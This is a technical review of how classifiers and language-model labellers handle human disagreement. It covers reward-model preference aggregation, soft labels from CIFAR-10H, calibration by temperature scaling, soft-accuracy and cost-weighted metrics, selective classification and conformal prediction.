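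No model was consistently more cautious than the others. On the 73 conditions from the working agent's rules, GPT-4o answered "decidable" 62 times and Llama 48 times, and GPT-4o gave the same answer on all but one of Llama's 48. A newer reasoning model that Rhodes added later answered "decidable" for 41% of the regulatory conditions that needed judgment and 92% of those in the agent's rules. Guerdan and colleagues also found that how a model settled unclear cases varied from task to task, so a developer can't measure it once and correct for it everywhere.

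Rhodes argues that the disagreement is a fault in the models rather than a sensible response to ambiguity. Rhodes reasons that if the conditions were truly ambiguous, the models would hedge, disagree evenly across the collections, and keep the same labels when the wording changed. But the models gave firm, opposing labels, and their disagreements were concentrated in the regulations. When Rhodes reworded the conditions with fixed templates that preserved their meaning, Claude Opus changed 33% of its borderline labels and 5% of its control labels. GPT-4o changed 44% of its borderline labels and 7% of its control labels.

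However, the models had to choose one of two labels and could not hedge. Rhodes set them to give their most probable answer each time, so a model that assigned 51% probability to "decidable" would give the same answer as one that assigned 99%. Two models that found both labels reasonable would contradict each other if they leaned toward different ones. Rewording would also be expected to change answers often near a decision boundary. And ambiguity should produce more disagreement in the regulations than in collections chosen for their obvious answers.

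The experiment is therefore good evidence that a single model's label is unreliable on borderline conditions, but it can't show whether the model detects that they are borderline. A researcher could test this by asking the same models for every reasonable label, or by recording the probabilities they assign to the two answers.

Another weakness is that a language model assigned the reference labels for the real rules. This affects the error rates but not the disagreement between models. Agreement was also low, between 0.34 and 0.48, on 53 FINRA rules that a person had sorted without seeing the models' answers. More detailed instructions with worked examples raised kappa on the regulations to between 0.55 and 0.69, but Rhodes found that the labels did not become more accurate. The instructions may have led the models to settle close cases in the same way as each other but differently from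 the reference.

Unanimous answers were not always reliable either. When all four models answered "decidable", that answer matched the reference label 97% of the time on the regulations but only 83% on the agent's rules, where all the models were biased in the same direction.

### Two decisions behind "neither"

A third answer helps only if its meaning is clear. Singh, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *When "Neutral" Means Irrelevant*, examined NormAd-ETI, a test whose third answer is unclear. It contains 2,615 short stories about everyday etiquette in 75 countries, and a language model must say whether the behaviour in each is acceptable by answering "yes", "no" or "neither". The "neither" items pair a story with a rule from a different group of cultures, so the label means that the rule does not apply, but the question doesn't explain this.

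One answer has to cover both whether a rule applies to a story and, if it does, whether the behaviour in the story follows it. If the rule is that guests should take off their shoes and the story is about tipping a waiter, the rule is irrelevant and the intended answer is "neither". If the rule is that guests should arrive on time and a guest arrives three minutes late, the rule is relevant, but a model might still answer "neither" because the case is borderline.

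Singh and colleagues tested five small open models and two recent commercial ones, GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash. They used the original question and also asked about each decision separately. The models saw the rule itself, the country with a general value, or only the country. These are averages over the seven models:

| Information shown | Accuracy, original question | "Neither" stories recognised | Score for whether the rule applies | Score for whether the behaviour follows it |
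|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rule | 78.4% | 47.0% | 0.63 | 0.88 |
| Country and a value | 61.2% | 14.1% | 0.24 | 0.68 |
| Country only | 54.6% | 4.8% | 0.04 | 0.53 |

The last two columns come from the separate questions. Each score is the share of correct answers for one label plus the share for the other, minus one, so guessing gives 0 and a perfect model gets 1.

Given only the country, the models could still judge behaviour fairly well but could hardly tell whether the rule applied. This difference is not visible in the overall accuracy. In this condition, Gemini scored 65.3% on the original question but recognised none of the "neither" stories. Since 69.5% of the stories are labelled "yes" or "no", it must have answered about 94% of those correctly.

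The test setup partly explains the models' errors. Whether a rule applies depends on its content, which the models were not given in this condition, and each "neither" story was shown with a different country from the one it was originally written for. Even a well-informed person would not have had enough information to give the intended answer.

Adding a definition of "neither" raised the share of these stories that the models recognised by 33 percentage points when they were given the rule, and by 12 points when they were given only the country. It also lowered accuracy on the "yes" and "no" stories by 13 and 6 points. A clause that permitted the answer without explaining it raised recognition from 47% to 66% when the models were given the rule. More than half of the 33-point gain may therefore have come from the models being more likely to answer "neither", rather than from the definition.

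Singh and colleagues also tried a single question with four options that spelled out both decisions. With only the country shown, the models correctly labelled 69% of the "neither" stories but also gave that label to 59% of the other stories.

Asking two separate questions worked better for the commercial models. When they could see the rule, their answers about its relevance did not depend on whether the behaviour was acceptable. The small models still mixed up the two decisions. When they could see the rule, they called it inapplicable 37.8 percentage points more often for unacceptable behaviour than for acceptable behaviour, although it was equally relevant to both. Singh and colleagues reduced this effect in one of the small models, Gemma-4B, but did not remove it, by having the model write out its reasons. The test labels a rule relevant or irrelevant according to how it was paired with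 a story, so a foreign rule that happened to suit a story would still count as irrelevant.

### When people prefer different responses

Forced choice also affects how developers train language models on human preferences. People compare two responses to the same request and say which is better, and a reward model learns to give each response a score that predicts these choices. Developers commonly use the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that people prefer response A to response B depends only on the difference between their scores:

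probability of preferring A = 1 / (1 + e^(−(score of A − score of B)))

This is the softmax for two categories, with the scores as logits, so split votes have the same effect as in a cat-or-dog classifier. If 60% of people prefer A, training on individual choices settles at a score difference of 0.41, the natural logarithm of 0.6/0.4, while training on only the majority's choice keeps widening the difference.

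The score difference does not measure how strongly people prefer one response to another. If everyone finds two responses equally good and picks at random, the best-fitting difference is zero. It is also zero if half the people strongly prefer A and the other half strongly prefer B. The choice of response matters little in the first case, but in the second, a system that adapts to the individual would serve people better.

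People with no preference can also change which response gets the higher score. Suppose that 30% prefer A, 20% prefer B and 50% think they are equally good:

| Treatment of people with no preference | Share for A | Best score difference |
|---|---|---|
| They must choose, and 80% pick A | 70% | 0.85 |
| They must choose, and 80% pick B | 40% | −0.41 |
| They may answer "tie", and the developer drops ties | 60% | 0.41 |
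| They may answer "tie", and each tie counts as half a vote for each response | 55% | 0.20 |

In the second row, B gets the higher score although more people prefer A. This could happen if B is longer and people with no preference tend to pick the longer response. Guerdan and colleagues recommend a clearly defined "tie" option for such comparisons. But the basic Bradley–Terry model has no outcome for a tie, so the developer has to drop ties, split them or extend the model. Dropping them hides how many people had no preference, and splitting them makes an indifferent group look the same as an evenly divided one.

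A single score per response also limits how well the reward model can represent different tastes. If 60% of people prefer brief answers and 40% prefer detailed ones, the model can predict that split, but a system that always picks the higher-scoring response will give everyone brief answers.

With three responses, the model may not even predict the votes correctly. Suppose one third of people rank them A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. No set of scores can reproduce this cycle. If the training data contain equally many comparisons of each pair, the best fit gives all three responses the same score and predicts a 50% split on every pair, although every person has a clear order of preference.

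### Ties between scores

A language model that rates responses one at a time can express a tie by giving two of them the same score. Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, found that such ties are very common. They took 5,000 prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected response, and had 12 models rate the responses on scales from 1 to 5 and from 1 to 10. They then compared the ratings with GPT-4's preferences. The results for Llama 70B were:

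| Scale | Preferred response scored higher | Tie | Preferred response scored lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 50.1% | 42.5% | 7.4% |
| 1 to 10 | 61.2% | 27.1% | 11.7% |

The finer scale reduced ties by 15.4 percentage points. Agreement with GPT-4 rose by 11.1 points and disagreement by 4.3. The model could therefore detect a difference between the responses in many of the pairs that tied on the shorter scale. The ratings were also unstable. When Girrbach and colleagues repeated each rating ten times with some randomness in the model's output, even the most consistent models gave their most common rating only 70% to 80% of the time.

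One of their remedies is to average the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model gives each one. If a model gives 60% to a rating of 4 and 40% to a rating of 5, the response scores 4.4 instead of 4. This makes exact ties rare and removes the randomness. A second method uses the probability that the model answers "yes" when asked if a response is good. Together, the two methods improved average accuracy in choosing the preferred response by up to five percentage points over ordinary ratings on the ten-point scale.

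Girrbach and colleagues left pairs with no clear winner out of these accuracy tests, so a method could only gain by breaking a tie correctly. The tests can't show whether a small difference in scores, such as 4.41 against 4.40, reflects a real preference or separates two responses that people would consider equally good. They also don't show whether the scores are close when people are divided. To find out, a developer would need to test the method on pairs that people had marked as ties and on pairs with many individual votes.

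## What changes when disagreement is kept in the data?

If several people have labelled the same item, a developer can use all their answers, either to train the classifier or to correct its confidence afterwards. Both methods improve the classifier's probabilities, but only training can teach a network which items people disagree about.

### Putting every vote into the loss

Suppose seven of ten people label a photograph "cat" and three label it "dog". A developer can turn these votes into a 70/30 soft label, or put the photograph into the training set ten times, with seven copies labelled "cat" and three labelled "dog". The ten losses add up to ten times the soft-label loss, so both methods train the network towards 70% for "cat".

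The two methods still differ in practice. When photographs are repeated once per vote, one with 50 votes counts ten times as much as one with five, unless the developer corrects for this. The network also adjusts its weights after processing only some of a photograph's votes, so its prediction fluctuates around 70%. And the training set grows with the number of votes, which slows training.

### Half a million judgments on small photographs

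*Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (Peterson, Battleday and colleagues, 2019) introduced CIFAR-10H, the set of human votes used in many of the experiments described so far. It contains 511,400 judgments on the 10,000 test photographs of CIFAR-10. The researchers chose these photographs partly for their low resolution, because people rarely disagree about sharp pictures of distinct categories. Each of 2,571 paid online workers sorted 200 photographs, 20 from each category. An obvious photograph followed every 20 as an attention check, and the researchers removed the 14 workers who got fewer than 75% of these checks right.

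Peterson and colleagues then trained eight network designs on these photographs, once with the votes as soft labels and once with ordinary hard labels. Each network saw 9,000 photographs. These are the averages on two sets of new photographs, both scored against a single correct label:

| Test photographs | Accuracy, hard labels | Accuracy, soft labels | Cross-entropy, hard labels | Cross-entropy, soft labels |
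|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 83.5% | 84.5% | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Less typical ImageNet photographs | 49.4% | 51.4% | 2.9 | 1.8 |

The second set stretches the categories, for example by counting zebras as horses and gazelles as deer. Accuracy rose only slightly on both sets, but cross-entropy fell by 29% and 38%. The networks trained on votes were far less confident when they were wrong and only a little less confident when they were right. Their second choices also matched people's more often. Peterson and colleagues report that these networks were significantly more resistant to adversarial attacks, which make small changes to a picture so that a network will misclassify it.

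An accuracy of 84% is low for CIFAR-10, because the network was trained on only 9,000 photographs. The gain may be a different size in a network trained on many more.

Soft labels of any kind lower a network's confidence, so Peterson and colleagues also tested whether the human votes mattered. They took networks that had already learned from ordinary CIFAR-10 labels and trained them further with different targets. In each cell of this table, the first number is for a network called VGG and the second for one called DenseNet:

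| Target in further training | Cross-entropy against human votes | Cross-entropy against the official label |
|---|---|---|
| Official hard label | 0.54 / 0.59 | 0.20 / 0.14 |
| Official labels with blended photographs (mixup) | 0.47 / 0.36 | 0.20 / 0.13 |
| One soft label for each category | 0.42 / 0.39 | 0.22 / 0.18 |
| Each photograph's own soft label | 0.34 / 0.32 | 0.21 / 0.17 |
| Hard labels drawn from the photograph's votes | 0.35 / 0.31 | 0.21 / 0.16 |

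Singh and Pakrashi's average for CIFAR-10H implies that the lowest possible cross-entropy against the votes is about 0.17. Training on each photograph's own soft label instead of the official hard labels therefore removed between half and two thirds of the loss above that minimum.

The most informative comparison is between the third and fourth rows. From a soft label for the whole category, a network can learn that people sometimes mistake cats for dogs, but not which cats they mistake. Training on each photograph's own votes lowered the loss further, from 0.42 to 0.34 for VGG, so the networks learned something about which photographs are ambiguous. Hard labels drawn from the votes worked equally well, as the loss calculation suggests.

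Training on the votes made the fit to the official labels slightly worse, because people sometimes disagree with those labels. But on 2,000 newly collected photographs, the loss against a single correct label also fell, from 0.59 to 0.48 for VGG.

New votes can also improve accuracy simply by correcting mistakes. If 50 people look again at a photograph, their most common answer may differ from a wrong original label and correct it. *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026) separates this effect from that of keeping the disagreement by also training on the new majority label alone. It finds that the greater benefit of soft labels is in calibration. On items that divided people, networks trained on soft labels matched the votes significantly better than those trained on the original labels. On items without disagreement, soft labels mostly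 did about as well as the new majority label.

### Simple methods against complicated ones

Most projects have far fewer than 50 votes per item, and many methods are meant to make better use of them. In *Training and Evaluating with Human Label Variation*, Kurniawan, Mistica and colleagues (2025) compared 14 such methods on six collections of texts. The tasks included recognising hate speech, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and sorting people's legal problems by area of law. Five of the collections had between three and six labels per text on average, and the other had 100. The researchers trained small language models on all six and an eight-billion-parameter LLaMA model on the five English ones.

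Each combination of collection, model and scoring measure counted as one setting. Soft labels beat majority-vote labels in 68 of 78 settings, and so did repeating each text once per label. One of these two methods was among the best in about 90% of the settings. Eight of the ten exceptions for soft labels involved measures that score only the top answer, so a developer who needs only that answer may gain little from soft labels.

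Some of the more complicated methods were attempts to model the labellers. One gave each labeller a separate output and averaged the results, so predictions of 60%, 30% and 90% for three labellers became 60%. Another gave more weight to texts whose labellers usually agreed with the majority. A third used only the label that the model already rated most likely, so the model's prediction went uncorrected whenever at least one labeller had chosen the same label. It did consistently worse than majority voting on the Arabic collection and on the one with 100 labels per text.

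Repeating each text once per label worked better than soft labels for LLaMA on two collections, including the one with 100 labels per text. Soft labels still did worse when the model was trained for equally many steps. Kurniawan and colleagues suspect that a large model benefits from being free to fit one label at a time, but they didn't test this. Repetition made the training set for the 100-label collection 100 times larger, so starting with soft labels takes less computation.

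### How much agreement should a label need?

Projects that rely on volunteers often accept the most common answer as a hard label if enough volunteers agree, and discard the item otherwise. A strict threshold for agreement gives cleaner labels but removes many of the difficult items.

Hockerts, Stewart and colleagues (2026), in *Camera trap classification with deep learning under ground truth uncertainty*, varied this threshold for photographs of Kenyan wildlife. Twelve volunteers had named the animal in each photograph. The researchers trained networks on 700 images for each of 17 species or groups, requiring 66%, 90% or 100% agreement among the volunteers, and tested them on photographs that an expert had labelled. The 66% threshold gave the best overall accuracy, and it helped most on photographs the volunteers disagreed about. Results were similar but weaker on a second collection, from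 the Serengeti.

Part of the gain may come from having more distinct photographs. With a threshold of 100%, only 351 photographs of helmeted guineafowl qualified, so the researchers duplicated 349 of them to reach 700. This species also benefited most from a looser threshold, but buffalo, which needed no duplicates, improved as well.

The benefit also had limits. When Hockerts and colleagues trained networks on the Serengeti photographs and then on the Kenyan ones, the threshold used for the first set made no consistent difference to the final result. Looser thresholds also generally meant longer training. Every accepted label was still a hard label, so the experiment shows the value of including difficult examples but does not show whether it helps to tell a network how much people disagreed about them.

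Filtering can make a test misleading too. Sucar, del Burgo and Serrano-Pérez (2026), in *Deep learning from the crowd*, trained networks to sort galaxies by shape, using volunteers' votes from the Galaxy Zoo project. They measured agreement on an image by summing the squares of each category's share of the votes. A unanimous image scores 1, a 70/30 split 0.58 and an even two-way split 0.5.

A network trained and tested only on images with agreement of at least 0.7 matched the most common answer on 99.75% of them. The filter had removed the hard images from the test as well as from training, so this score doesn't show that strict filtering works best. On the full test set, the best single network was trained with a threshold of only 0.3, which kept nearly all the training images, and it matched the most common answer on 90.9% of the test images.

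Even that figure depends on counting the most common answer as correct. If an image has an agreement score below 0.4, its most popular category has at most 63% of the votes, so a network that assigns a different category has not clearly made a mistake.

### Dividing every logit by one number

A developer who can't retrain a network can still correct its confidence. The usual method, temperature scaling, divides all the logits by one number, the temperature T. Suppose the logit for "cat" is four higher than the logit for "dog":

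| Temperature | Gap after division | Probability of cat |
|---|---|---|
| 0.62 | 6.5 | 99.8% |
| 1 | 4.0 | 98.2% |
| 2 | 2.0 | 88.1% |
| 3 | 1.3 | 79.1% |

Changing T never changes the top category. The developer chooses the T that gives the lowest cross-entropy on labelled items that the network did not train on. The chosen value therefore depends on whether those labels are majority votes or individual answers.

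Tao and colleagues illustrate this with artificial data in three clusters. In two of them, every point has one correct label. In the middle cluster, simulated labellers choose one category 70% of the time and another 30% of the time, so the majority vote is always the first. The researchers trained a small network on the votes, corrected it with three standard methods, and measured its calibration error against the votes and against the simulated labellers:

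| Correction, fitted to majority votes | Error against votes | Error against labellers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.25% | 6.26% |
| Temperature scaling | 1.11% | 9.64% |
| Platt scaling | 0.68% | 9.70% |
| Histogram binning | 1.32% | 9.65% |

Platt scaling adjusts each logit separately, and histogram binning replaces the confidence in each range with the observed accuracy. All three corrections improved the score developers normally check and worsened the other. The fitted temperature was 0.62, so scaling raised the network's confidence. This makes sense if the votes are the truth, because the network predicted nearly every vote correctly. But if the clusters are the same size, a network that is 100% confident everywhere is 30 points too confident in the middle one, which gives an average error of 10%, and the corrected networks were close to that.

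Tao and colleagues also tested the corrections on real votes, using a ResNet-50 with 97.3% accuracy. They fitted the corrections on half of the CIFAR-10H photographs and measured the error on the other half by repeatedly drawing one person's answer for each photograph.

| Correction | Temperature | Calibration error against labellers | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 4.97% | 0.120 |
| Temperature fitted to majority votes | 2.03 | 4.29% | 0.112 |
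| Temperature fitted to one human label per photograph | 3.14 | 1.45% | 0.111 |
| Temperature fitted to all the votes | 3.18 | 1.51% | 0.110 |
| Confidence curve fitted to all the votes | none | 0.72% | 0.115 |

Using one randomly chosen answer per photograph worked as well as using about 51. With 5,000 photographs, that still gives 5,000 answers for estimating a single number, the temperature, which varied by only about 0.04 across five repetitions. A project can therefore get most of this improvement without collecting many answers per item, provided that it keeps individual answers for a few thousand items.

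More flexible corrections did not help when they were learned from majority votes. One method that chose a separate temperature for each photograph left an error of 4.40%. On ChaosNLI, the collection of sentence pairs with 100 labels each, temperature scaling on majority votes left a RoBERTa model with an error of 10.55%. Using one human label per pair reduced this to 2.82%.

Tao and colleagues propose artificial soft labels for developers who have only majority votes. They calculate how far the network's average confidence in the voted category falls short of 100% and spread that amount evenly over all the categories. This reduced the error for ResNet-50 to 1.57%, but the reduction ranged from 9% to 77% across all eight combinations of network and collection. The method uses the network's own uncertainty as an estimate of human disagreement, so a network that was nearly certain of everything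 would produce almost no correction.

### Average confidence and individual photographs

For each photograph, the Brier score in the table adds up the squared differences between the network's probability for each category and the share of labellers who chose it, so a perfect match scores zero. Fitting the temperature to a human label instead of the vote cut the calibration error by about two thirds, but lowered the Brier score only from 0.112 to 0.111.

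A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose people agree completely on nine photographs and split 70/30 on a tenth. The network picks the most popular category every time, with the same confidence in each photograph:

| | 99.9% confidence | 97% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration error against labellers | 2.9 points | 0 |
| Gap on each clear photograph | 0.1 points | 3 points |
| Gap on the divided photograph | 29.9 points | 27 points |
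| Brier score | 0.018 | 0.016 |

The network's 97% confidence equals the average share of people who agree with its labels, so it is perfectly calibrated. But that confidence is slightly too low for each clear photograph and far too high for the one people disagree about, and nothing in the output shows which photographs are which.

A real network's confidence varies from photograph to photograph, but using one temperature for all of them adds no information about any particular photograph. The last row of results for ResNet-50 also shows this, since the fitted confidence curve had the lowest calibration error but a worse Brier score than temperature scaling on votes.

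The Brier score may understate the benefit of a better temperature. Cross-entropy against the votes, which penalises near-certainty much more heavily when people choose another category, fell from 0.363 to 0.296. The better temperature matters to anyone who acts on a stated confidence of 99.9%, but it doesn't help someone who wants to send the most ambiguous photographs to a person.

Peterson and colleagues did not compare their soft-label networks with a hard-label network whose temperature had been corrected, so some of their improvement may reflect generally lower confidence. But soft labels for whole categories also lower confidence, and networks trained on each photograph's own votes did better than networks trained on those. The votes are therefore more useful for telling clear photographs from ambiguous ones when they are used in training than when they are used for a single correction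 afterwards.

### Scoring without a single right answer

Suppose a test set has 800 photographs on which everyone agrees and 200 on which people split 70/30. If each photograph's correct answer comes from one randomly chosen person, even the best possible classifier will average only 94%, because it can't predict which answer that person will give. Scoring against the majority vote raises the maximum to 100%, but it penalizes choosing the minority label on a divided photograph as much as calling an obvious cat a dog.

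Accuracy also doesn't measure the probabilities that soft labels are meant to improve. *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) found that most papers introducing methods for learning from disagreement still evaluated them against hard labels.

According to Tao and colleagues, Baan and colleagues have argued that calibration error is not well defined when people truly disagree, because there is no single correct label to compare the answer with. Baan and colleagues recommend comparing the network's uncertainty with people's uncertainty on each item. Tao and colleagues still use a modified form of calibration error to measure how overconfident the network will seem to a user who sees one person's answer at a time, and they report the Brier score and cross-entropy alongside it. The example with ten photographs supports checking individual items, as Baan and colleagues prefer, because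 its perfect average conceals an error on every photograph.

Kurniawan and colleagues propose soft accuracy, a measure that is easier to interpret. For each category, it takes the smaller of the share of people who chose that category and the probability the network gave it, then adds these up. If people split 70/30 and the network's probabilities are 90/10, soft accuracy is 0.7 + 0.1, or 80%. They compared several measures with the judgments of 18 lawyers, who saw pairs of predictions about legal problems and chose the more accurate one in each pair. A version of soft accuracy for texts with several labels was one of the two measures that agreed best with the lawyers.

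Soft accuracy can still reward the wrong prediction. Suppose a network can't tell ten comments apart, but everyone finds two of them hateful and nobody finds the other eight hateful. A sensible probability of hatefulness for each comment is 20%, which gives a soft accuracy of 68%. Predicting 0% for every comment gives 80%. The 20% prediction gets the better score under both cross-entropy and the Brier score. Kurniawan and colleagues encountered this problem when they used soft accuracy as a training objective. On a hate-speech collection, one model learned to predict zero for every text, which they attribute to the small number of hateful examples.

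All these measures also need enough votes per item. If the true split is 70/30 but only three people answer, the observed share can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. A network that correctly predicts 70% would have an average soft accuracy of 79%. With 50 votes, it would reach about 95%. Training can use one label per item because it averages over many items, but checking the network's predictions for individual items requires enough votes on each one.

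### Making some mistakes cost less

Kang and Mussmann (2026), in *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation*, keep a single answer per item but make errors on divided items count less. For a yes-or-no question, they define the cost of a mistake as the size of

ln((yes votes + 1) / (no votes + 1))

If ten people all say "yes", the penalty for a wrong answer is 2.40. If they split six to four, the penalty is 0.34, and if they split evenly there is none. The final score is the total penalty for the classifier's mistakes divided by the penalty for getting every item wrong. When all items have the same penalty, this is the ordinary error rate.

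| Task and model | Error rate | Cost-weighted error |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments, word-frequency model | 5.3% | 1.8% |
| Toxic comments, fully trained RoBERTa | 4.7% | 1.8% |
| Injured turkeys, fully trained ResNet-50 | 4.8% | 2.3% |

Most of the mistakes were on items that people had also disagreed on. RoBERTa made fewer errors than the much simpler word-frequency model, but their cost-weighted error was the same to one decimal place. RoBERTa's advantage therefore seems to come mostly from close cases, where the correct answer is doubtful.

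Kang and Mussmann tried using the costs in training by giving costly items more weight, selecting them more often or training a model to predict the costs, but these methods did not reliably help. They cite earlier work which found that such weights lose their effect when a network can separate all its training examples. This fits Soudry and colleagues' result, since the maximum-margin boundary depends on the examples' positions, not their weights.

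The formula assumes that a mistake matters less when people disagree, which isn't always true. Doctors may be divided over a scan because it shows an early cancer, and missing it could be very harmful. The size of the panel also affects the score, because a unanimous vote of 100 people gives a penalty of 4.62, nearly twice that of ten. And because only the final answer counts, a classifier gets the same score whether it gives its answer on a divided item a probability of 51% or 99%. The method is useful for deciding which classifier makes fewer indefensible mistakes, but it can't replace a check of the probabilities.

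### What the votes cost and what they contain

Peterson and colleagues paid each worker $1.50 for about 15 minutes, or roughly $3,900 in total and 39 cents per photograph. At that rate, labeling a million photographs would cost about $390,000. Labels from doctors or lawyers would cost far more. It would be cheaper to collect one answer per item for training and for fitting the temperature, and many answers per item only for a smaller test set.

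Votes also contain mistakes, although *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) says that variation between labellers "isn't noise". Sucar and colleagues list labellers' errors, faults in the interface and incomplete instructions as causes of disagreement, along with real ambiguity. A soft label combines all of these. If 4% of answers were random clicks among ten categories, the soft label for an obvious cat would be 96.4% "cat", with 0.4% for each of the other nine. A network that matched such labels would give wrong categories a total probability of 3.6% even when the photograph was clear.

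This risk is serious for CIFAR-10H, where on average only about two votes per photograph differ from the rest. People's second choices tend to be related categories, which random clicks would not favour, but a small share of votes for an unrelated category is poor evidence that a photograph is ambiguous.

Removing careless labellers fairly is hard. If a project drops people who often disagree with the majority, it also loses careful labellers who see the borderline cases differently. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (2025) reports that such filtering distorts the distribution of labels. Peterson and colleagues' attention checks largely avoid the problem because they test people only on obvious photographs, about which careful people are unlikely to disagree.

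Careful people can also make the same mistake as each other. When a spiral galaxy is small, faint or distant, its arms may not be visible, and volunteers tend to call it elliptical. The Galaxy Zoo team estimated and corrected this bias, but the corrected votes did not cover every category, so Sucar and colleagues used the original ones. A network trained on uncorrected votes, as hard or soft labels, will learn to call faint spirals elliptical. A galaxy's shape, unlike the label of a half-wild cat, does not depend on how people use a word. A developer should therefore treat the votes as evidence about that shape and correct them where other measurements show a bias.

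## When should a classifier decline, or give more than one label?

Even when a classifier's probabilities match the labellers' votes, the most probable category is not always the best answer. If labellers split 60 to 40 on whether a photograph shows a cat, the user might be better served by no answer, both labels, or a third label for unclear cases.

### The price of an error and the price of declining

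Suppose that a right answer costs nothing, a wrong answer costs 1, and declining costs c, which might be the price of asking a person. If the top category is right with probability p, answering costs 1 − p on average. Declining is cheaper when c is less than 1 − p, so the classifier should decline when

p < 1 − c

This is Chow's rule, named after C.-K. Chow, who worked on character recognition in the 1950s. With c = 0.2, the classifier should decline whenever its confidence is below 80%. A classifier with two categories always has a confidence of at least 50%, so it never declines if c is 0.5 or more.

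The rule needs the real chance of being right, but the classifier only has its own confidence. Here are two classifiers that face the same 60/40 photograph with c = 0.2:

| Confidence in "cat" | Decision | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Decline | 0.2 |
| 97% | Answer "cat" | 0.4 |

Training on majority-vote labels produces the second kind of classifier. A network that perfectly predicted the majority vote of 25 people would give this photograph 85% for "cat", so it would answer. It would decline only when fewer than about 58% of people agree on a label, although it should decline whenever fewer than 80% do. The rule therefore fails on the inputs it is meant for, because voting has removed the disagreement from the labels. In theory the developer could compensate by raising the threshold to 99.96%, but the network's confidence would then have to be accurate to a few hundredths of a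 percentage point.

The expected penalty for answering "cat" is 0.4 if an answer counts as wrong whenever a randomly chosen labeller would disagree with it. If answers are scored against the majority vote instead, "cat" is always right, and declining incurs an unnecessary penalty of 0.2.

### Putting the answers in order

A developer who doesn't trust a classifier's confidence values can still use them to rank its answers, for example by accepting the most confident 80% and declining the rest. A classifier with such a cut-off is called a selective classifier. Its coverage is the share of inputs it answers, and its selective accuracy is its accuracy on those inputs.

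Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, compare real classifiers with an ideal one that accepts all its correct answers before any wrong ones. If 80% of its answers are correct, the ideal classifier has a selective accuracy of 100% up to a coverage of 80%. Beyond that it has to accept mistakes, so its accuracy is 89% at a coverage of 90%. The gap at any coverage is the ideal accuracy minus the real one. Rabanser and Papernot show that it is at most the sum of five parts:

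- **Label noise:** the accepted inputs include some whose label nobody could predict with certainty.
- **Model error:** the classifier gives worse answers than the best possible one.
- **Ranking error:** its confidence puts likely mistakes ahead of likely correct answers.
- **Sampling error:** the developer measures accuracy on a limited number of examples.
- **Other causes:** training stops short of the best solution, or the new inputs differ from the training data.

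Ambiguity alone can prevent a classifier from accepting only the photographs it gets right. Suppose a test set has 50 clear photographs and 50 that split people 60 to 40, and each is scored against one random labeller. The best possible classifier gets about 80 of the 100 right. An ideal rule for declining would accept exactly those 80, but it would have to know in advance which labeller will be asked about each photograph. Without that knowledge, the best way to accept 80 photographs is to take the 50 clear ones and 30 of the divided ones, which gets about 68 right, or 85%. The 15-point gap comes entirely from label noise.

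If the classifier instead gave all 100 photographs the same confidence, it would accept 80 at random and get 80% of them right, a gap of 20 points. In the formula, label noise accounts for 20 points and ranking error for another 5. These add up to 25, so the total is an upper limit on the gap, not an exact breakdown of it. The published formula for model error also appears to contain a mistake, because if "cat" is the positive label, it assigns the largest possible error to a clear dog that the classifier correctly labels "dog".

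Rabanser and Papernot's measurements don't depend on that formula. They add up the gap over all levels of coverage to get a single area, with zero as the ideal. They tested two sizes of Gemma 3, an open language model, on two multiple-choice tests, ARC-Challenge (school science) and MMLU (general knowledge). The last column follows from the accuracy and gives the area that a random order would produce:

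| Test and model | Accuracy | Gap area | Gap area with random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge, 4 billion parameters | 56.2% | 0.114 | 0.32 |
| ARC-Challenge, 12 billion parameters | 68.9% | 0.091 | 0.26 |
| MMLU, 4 billion parameters | 59.6% | 0.107 | 0.31 |
| MMLU, 12 billion parameters | 74.5% | 0.082 | 0.22 |

The larger model has a smaller gap, which Rabanser and Papernot take as evidence that capacity helps. But in all four rows the gap is 35% to 37% of what a random order would give. The larger model gets more questions right but seems no better at distinguishing its wrong answers from its right ones.

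The difficulty of the questions mattered much more. The smaller model's gap area was 0.018 on the quarter of MMLU questions where people and language models agreed most, and 0.316 on the quarter where they agreed least. Ordering questions at random gives a gap area of at most 0.37 whatever the accuracy, so the model's confidence was little help in choosing which of the low-agreement questions to answer. Some of those questions may have been difficult or wrongly marked rather than ambiguous.

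Recalibrating with a single temperature barely narrows the gap, because it rarely changes how inputs rank by confidence, even with more than two categories. On CIFAR-100, temperature scaling improved calibration but left the gap almost unchanged. Averaging five separately trained networks reduced it the most.

Rabanser and Papernot also trained a small network to predict, from an image classifier's internal features, whether the classifier's answer would be wrong. On CIFAR-100 and a set of car photographs, the small network's advantage over the classifier's own confidence grew as the classifier trained, so the features contained information about likely mistakes that the probabilities did not express. On the ensemble, the small network had almost no advantage. This work comes close to the missing experiment on human votes, but it predicts errors against the official label rather than disagreement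 between people.

### Sets of labels with a guarantee

A classifier can also answer with a set, such as "cat or dog". Conformal prediction is a method for choosing such sets so that they contain the right label at a chosen rate. It works with any trained classifier:

1. Set aside n labelled examples and keep them out of training.
2. Record the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label of each one.
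3. Choose an acceptable rate of misses, α. Multiply it by n + 1, round down to get a whole number k, and use the k-th smallest recorded probability as the threshold.
4. For each new input, output every category whose probability is at least the threshold.

With 99 examples and α = 10%, the threshold is the tenth smallest probability. If that is 15%, a picture with 60% for cat, 35% for dog and 5% for rabbit gets the set "cat or dog", while one with 97% for cat gets only "cat".

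The set contains the correct label at least 90% of the time, because the probability recorded for a new example's correct label is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the order. The set misses the label only if that probability falls in the lowest ten places. This argument requires the examples to be exchangeable, meaning that any order of the old and new examples is equally likely, as when they all come at random from the same source. The guarantee holds even if the classifier is inaccurate or poorly calibrated, but a poor classifier produces larger sets.

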